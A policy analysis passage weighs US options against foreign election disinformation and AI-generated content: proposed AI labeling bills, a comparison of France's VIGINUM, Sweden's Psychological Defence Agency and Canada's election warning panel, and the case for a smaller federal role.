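Several bills would warn the public about AI-made content instead of naming its source. The AI Labeling Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced in 2023, would make developers build clear disclosures into their systems' output. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski proposed a narrower rule for political advertisements in 2024. Any such bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3 will die and would have to be reintroduced, and Trump could veto any that passes.

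Voters would learn more from labels about American campaigns, such as the Senate Republicans' AI-generated Talarico ad, than about Russian ones. A foreign operator can use a model that adds no label or crop the label out, and real footage with a false caption wouldn't need one. Labels also don't make a message much less persuasive. They require nothing from election offices, so states' distrust isn't an obstacle, but regulators would have to decide which political speech needs a label. A rule that makes developers mark everything their systems produce gives officials less discretion than one that requires officials to judge whether a particular ad is deceptive.

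### Three foreign designs

| | France | Sweden | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | VIGINUM, set up in 2021 under the prime minister's office | Psychological Defence Agency, set up in 2022 | Panel of five senior civil servants, set up in 2019 |
| Mandate | Detect and analyze foreign digital interference | Identify and counter foreign influence, and train the public and local authorities | Decide whether to warn the public during a national campaign |
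| Limit on domestic speech | Works from public content and looks for foreign, inauthentic activity; an ethics committee oversees it | Covers foreign campaigns, not domestic opinion | Can speak only if an incident threatens a free and fair election |

VIGINUM publishes evidence that outsiders can check. In May 2025 it released a technical report on 77 operations by Storm-1516, the network that later made the Talarico videos. Exposure did not stop the network, and VIGINUM can't see private messages. In the United States, a similar agency could work without data from election offices, and published evidence would make a politically motivated accusation easier to spot. But VIGINUM answers to the head of government, and an American version that answered to the president could stop publishing whenever its findings were inconvenient.

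Sweden's agency puts more effort into preparing people in advance. In early 2022 it warned about a campaign claiming that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. The claim kept circulating long afterward, partly because some parents had real grievances against the authorities. To protect domestic speech, the agency's mandate excludes domestic actors. It therefore did not cover a 2024 case in which a Swedish broadcaster reported that the Sweden Democrats, a large party, were running anonymous social media accounts. American county clerks could take similar training without revealing anything about their systems, though critics such as Marco Rubio might object to a government teaching citizens how to judge what they read.

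Even before 2025, presidential appointees made the final decision under the American notification framework. Canada's panel addresses this problem by giving the prime minister no veto, although it tells the prime minister and other party leaders before it speaks. Its weakness is a very high threshold for issuing a warning. In 2021, false claims about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of Parliament, spread in Chinese-language media, and he lost his seat. The panel issued no warning. A public inquiry later found it reasonably possible that the claims had affected his race, but could not be certain.

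Despite the panel's restraint, federal officials asked Facebook during the 2019 campaign to remove a false article about Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, and Facebook did, according to evidence at the same inquiry. An American version should therefore be able to inform but not to request removals. It would also need a lower threshold for races like Talarico's. Its members would need protection from dismissal, though American courts might not uphold that because the president has broad control over the executive branch. States wouldn't need to share information with the panel, but they would have to believe it, and they might find career officials from several agencies more credible than one appointee.

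### The case for a smaller federal role

Some people think rebuilding the old system would be a mistake. States run elections, and a service that one president can withdraw in a few weeks is unreliable. LoSapio told senators, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." Galicia, who favors a federal role, notes that the administration, in its order on national resilience, asks states and localities to lead on preparedness. She also concedes that critics of the old model had some real grounds for concern about speech.

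Recent experience gives this view some support. West Virginia and Minnesota found other help, X removed thousands of accounts, and private researchers identified the Talarico videos within about a day. Voters can also judge for themselves once they know who is speaking. A smaller federal role would address both objections well, since officials would have less power to misuse and states would have less to hand over.

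Its main weakness is that money and expertise are unevenly spread. Most local officials in the Brennan Center's survey had received no extra help. Companies can also drop their voluntary work when it becomes expensive or unpopular, and voters can't judge a source that nobody has identified. Even a much smaller federal government would have to collect intelligence abroad, prosecute crimes and tell people what it had learned. States could take over testing, training and most day-to-day alerts if someone paid for the counties that can't afford them.
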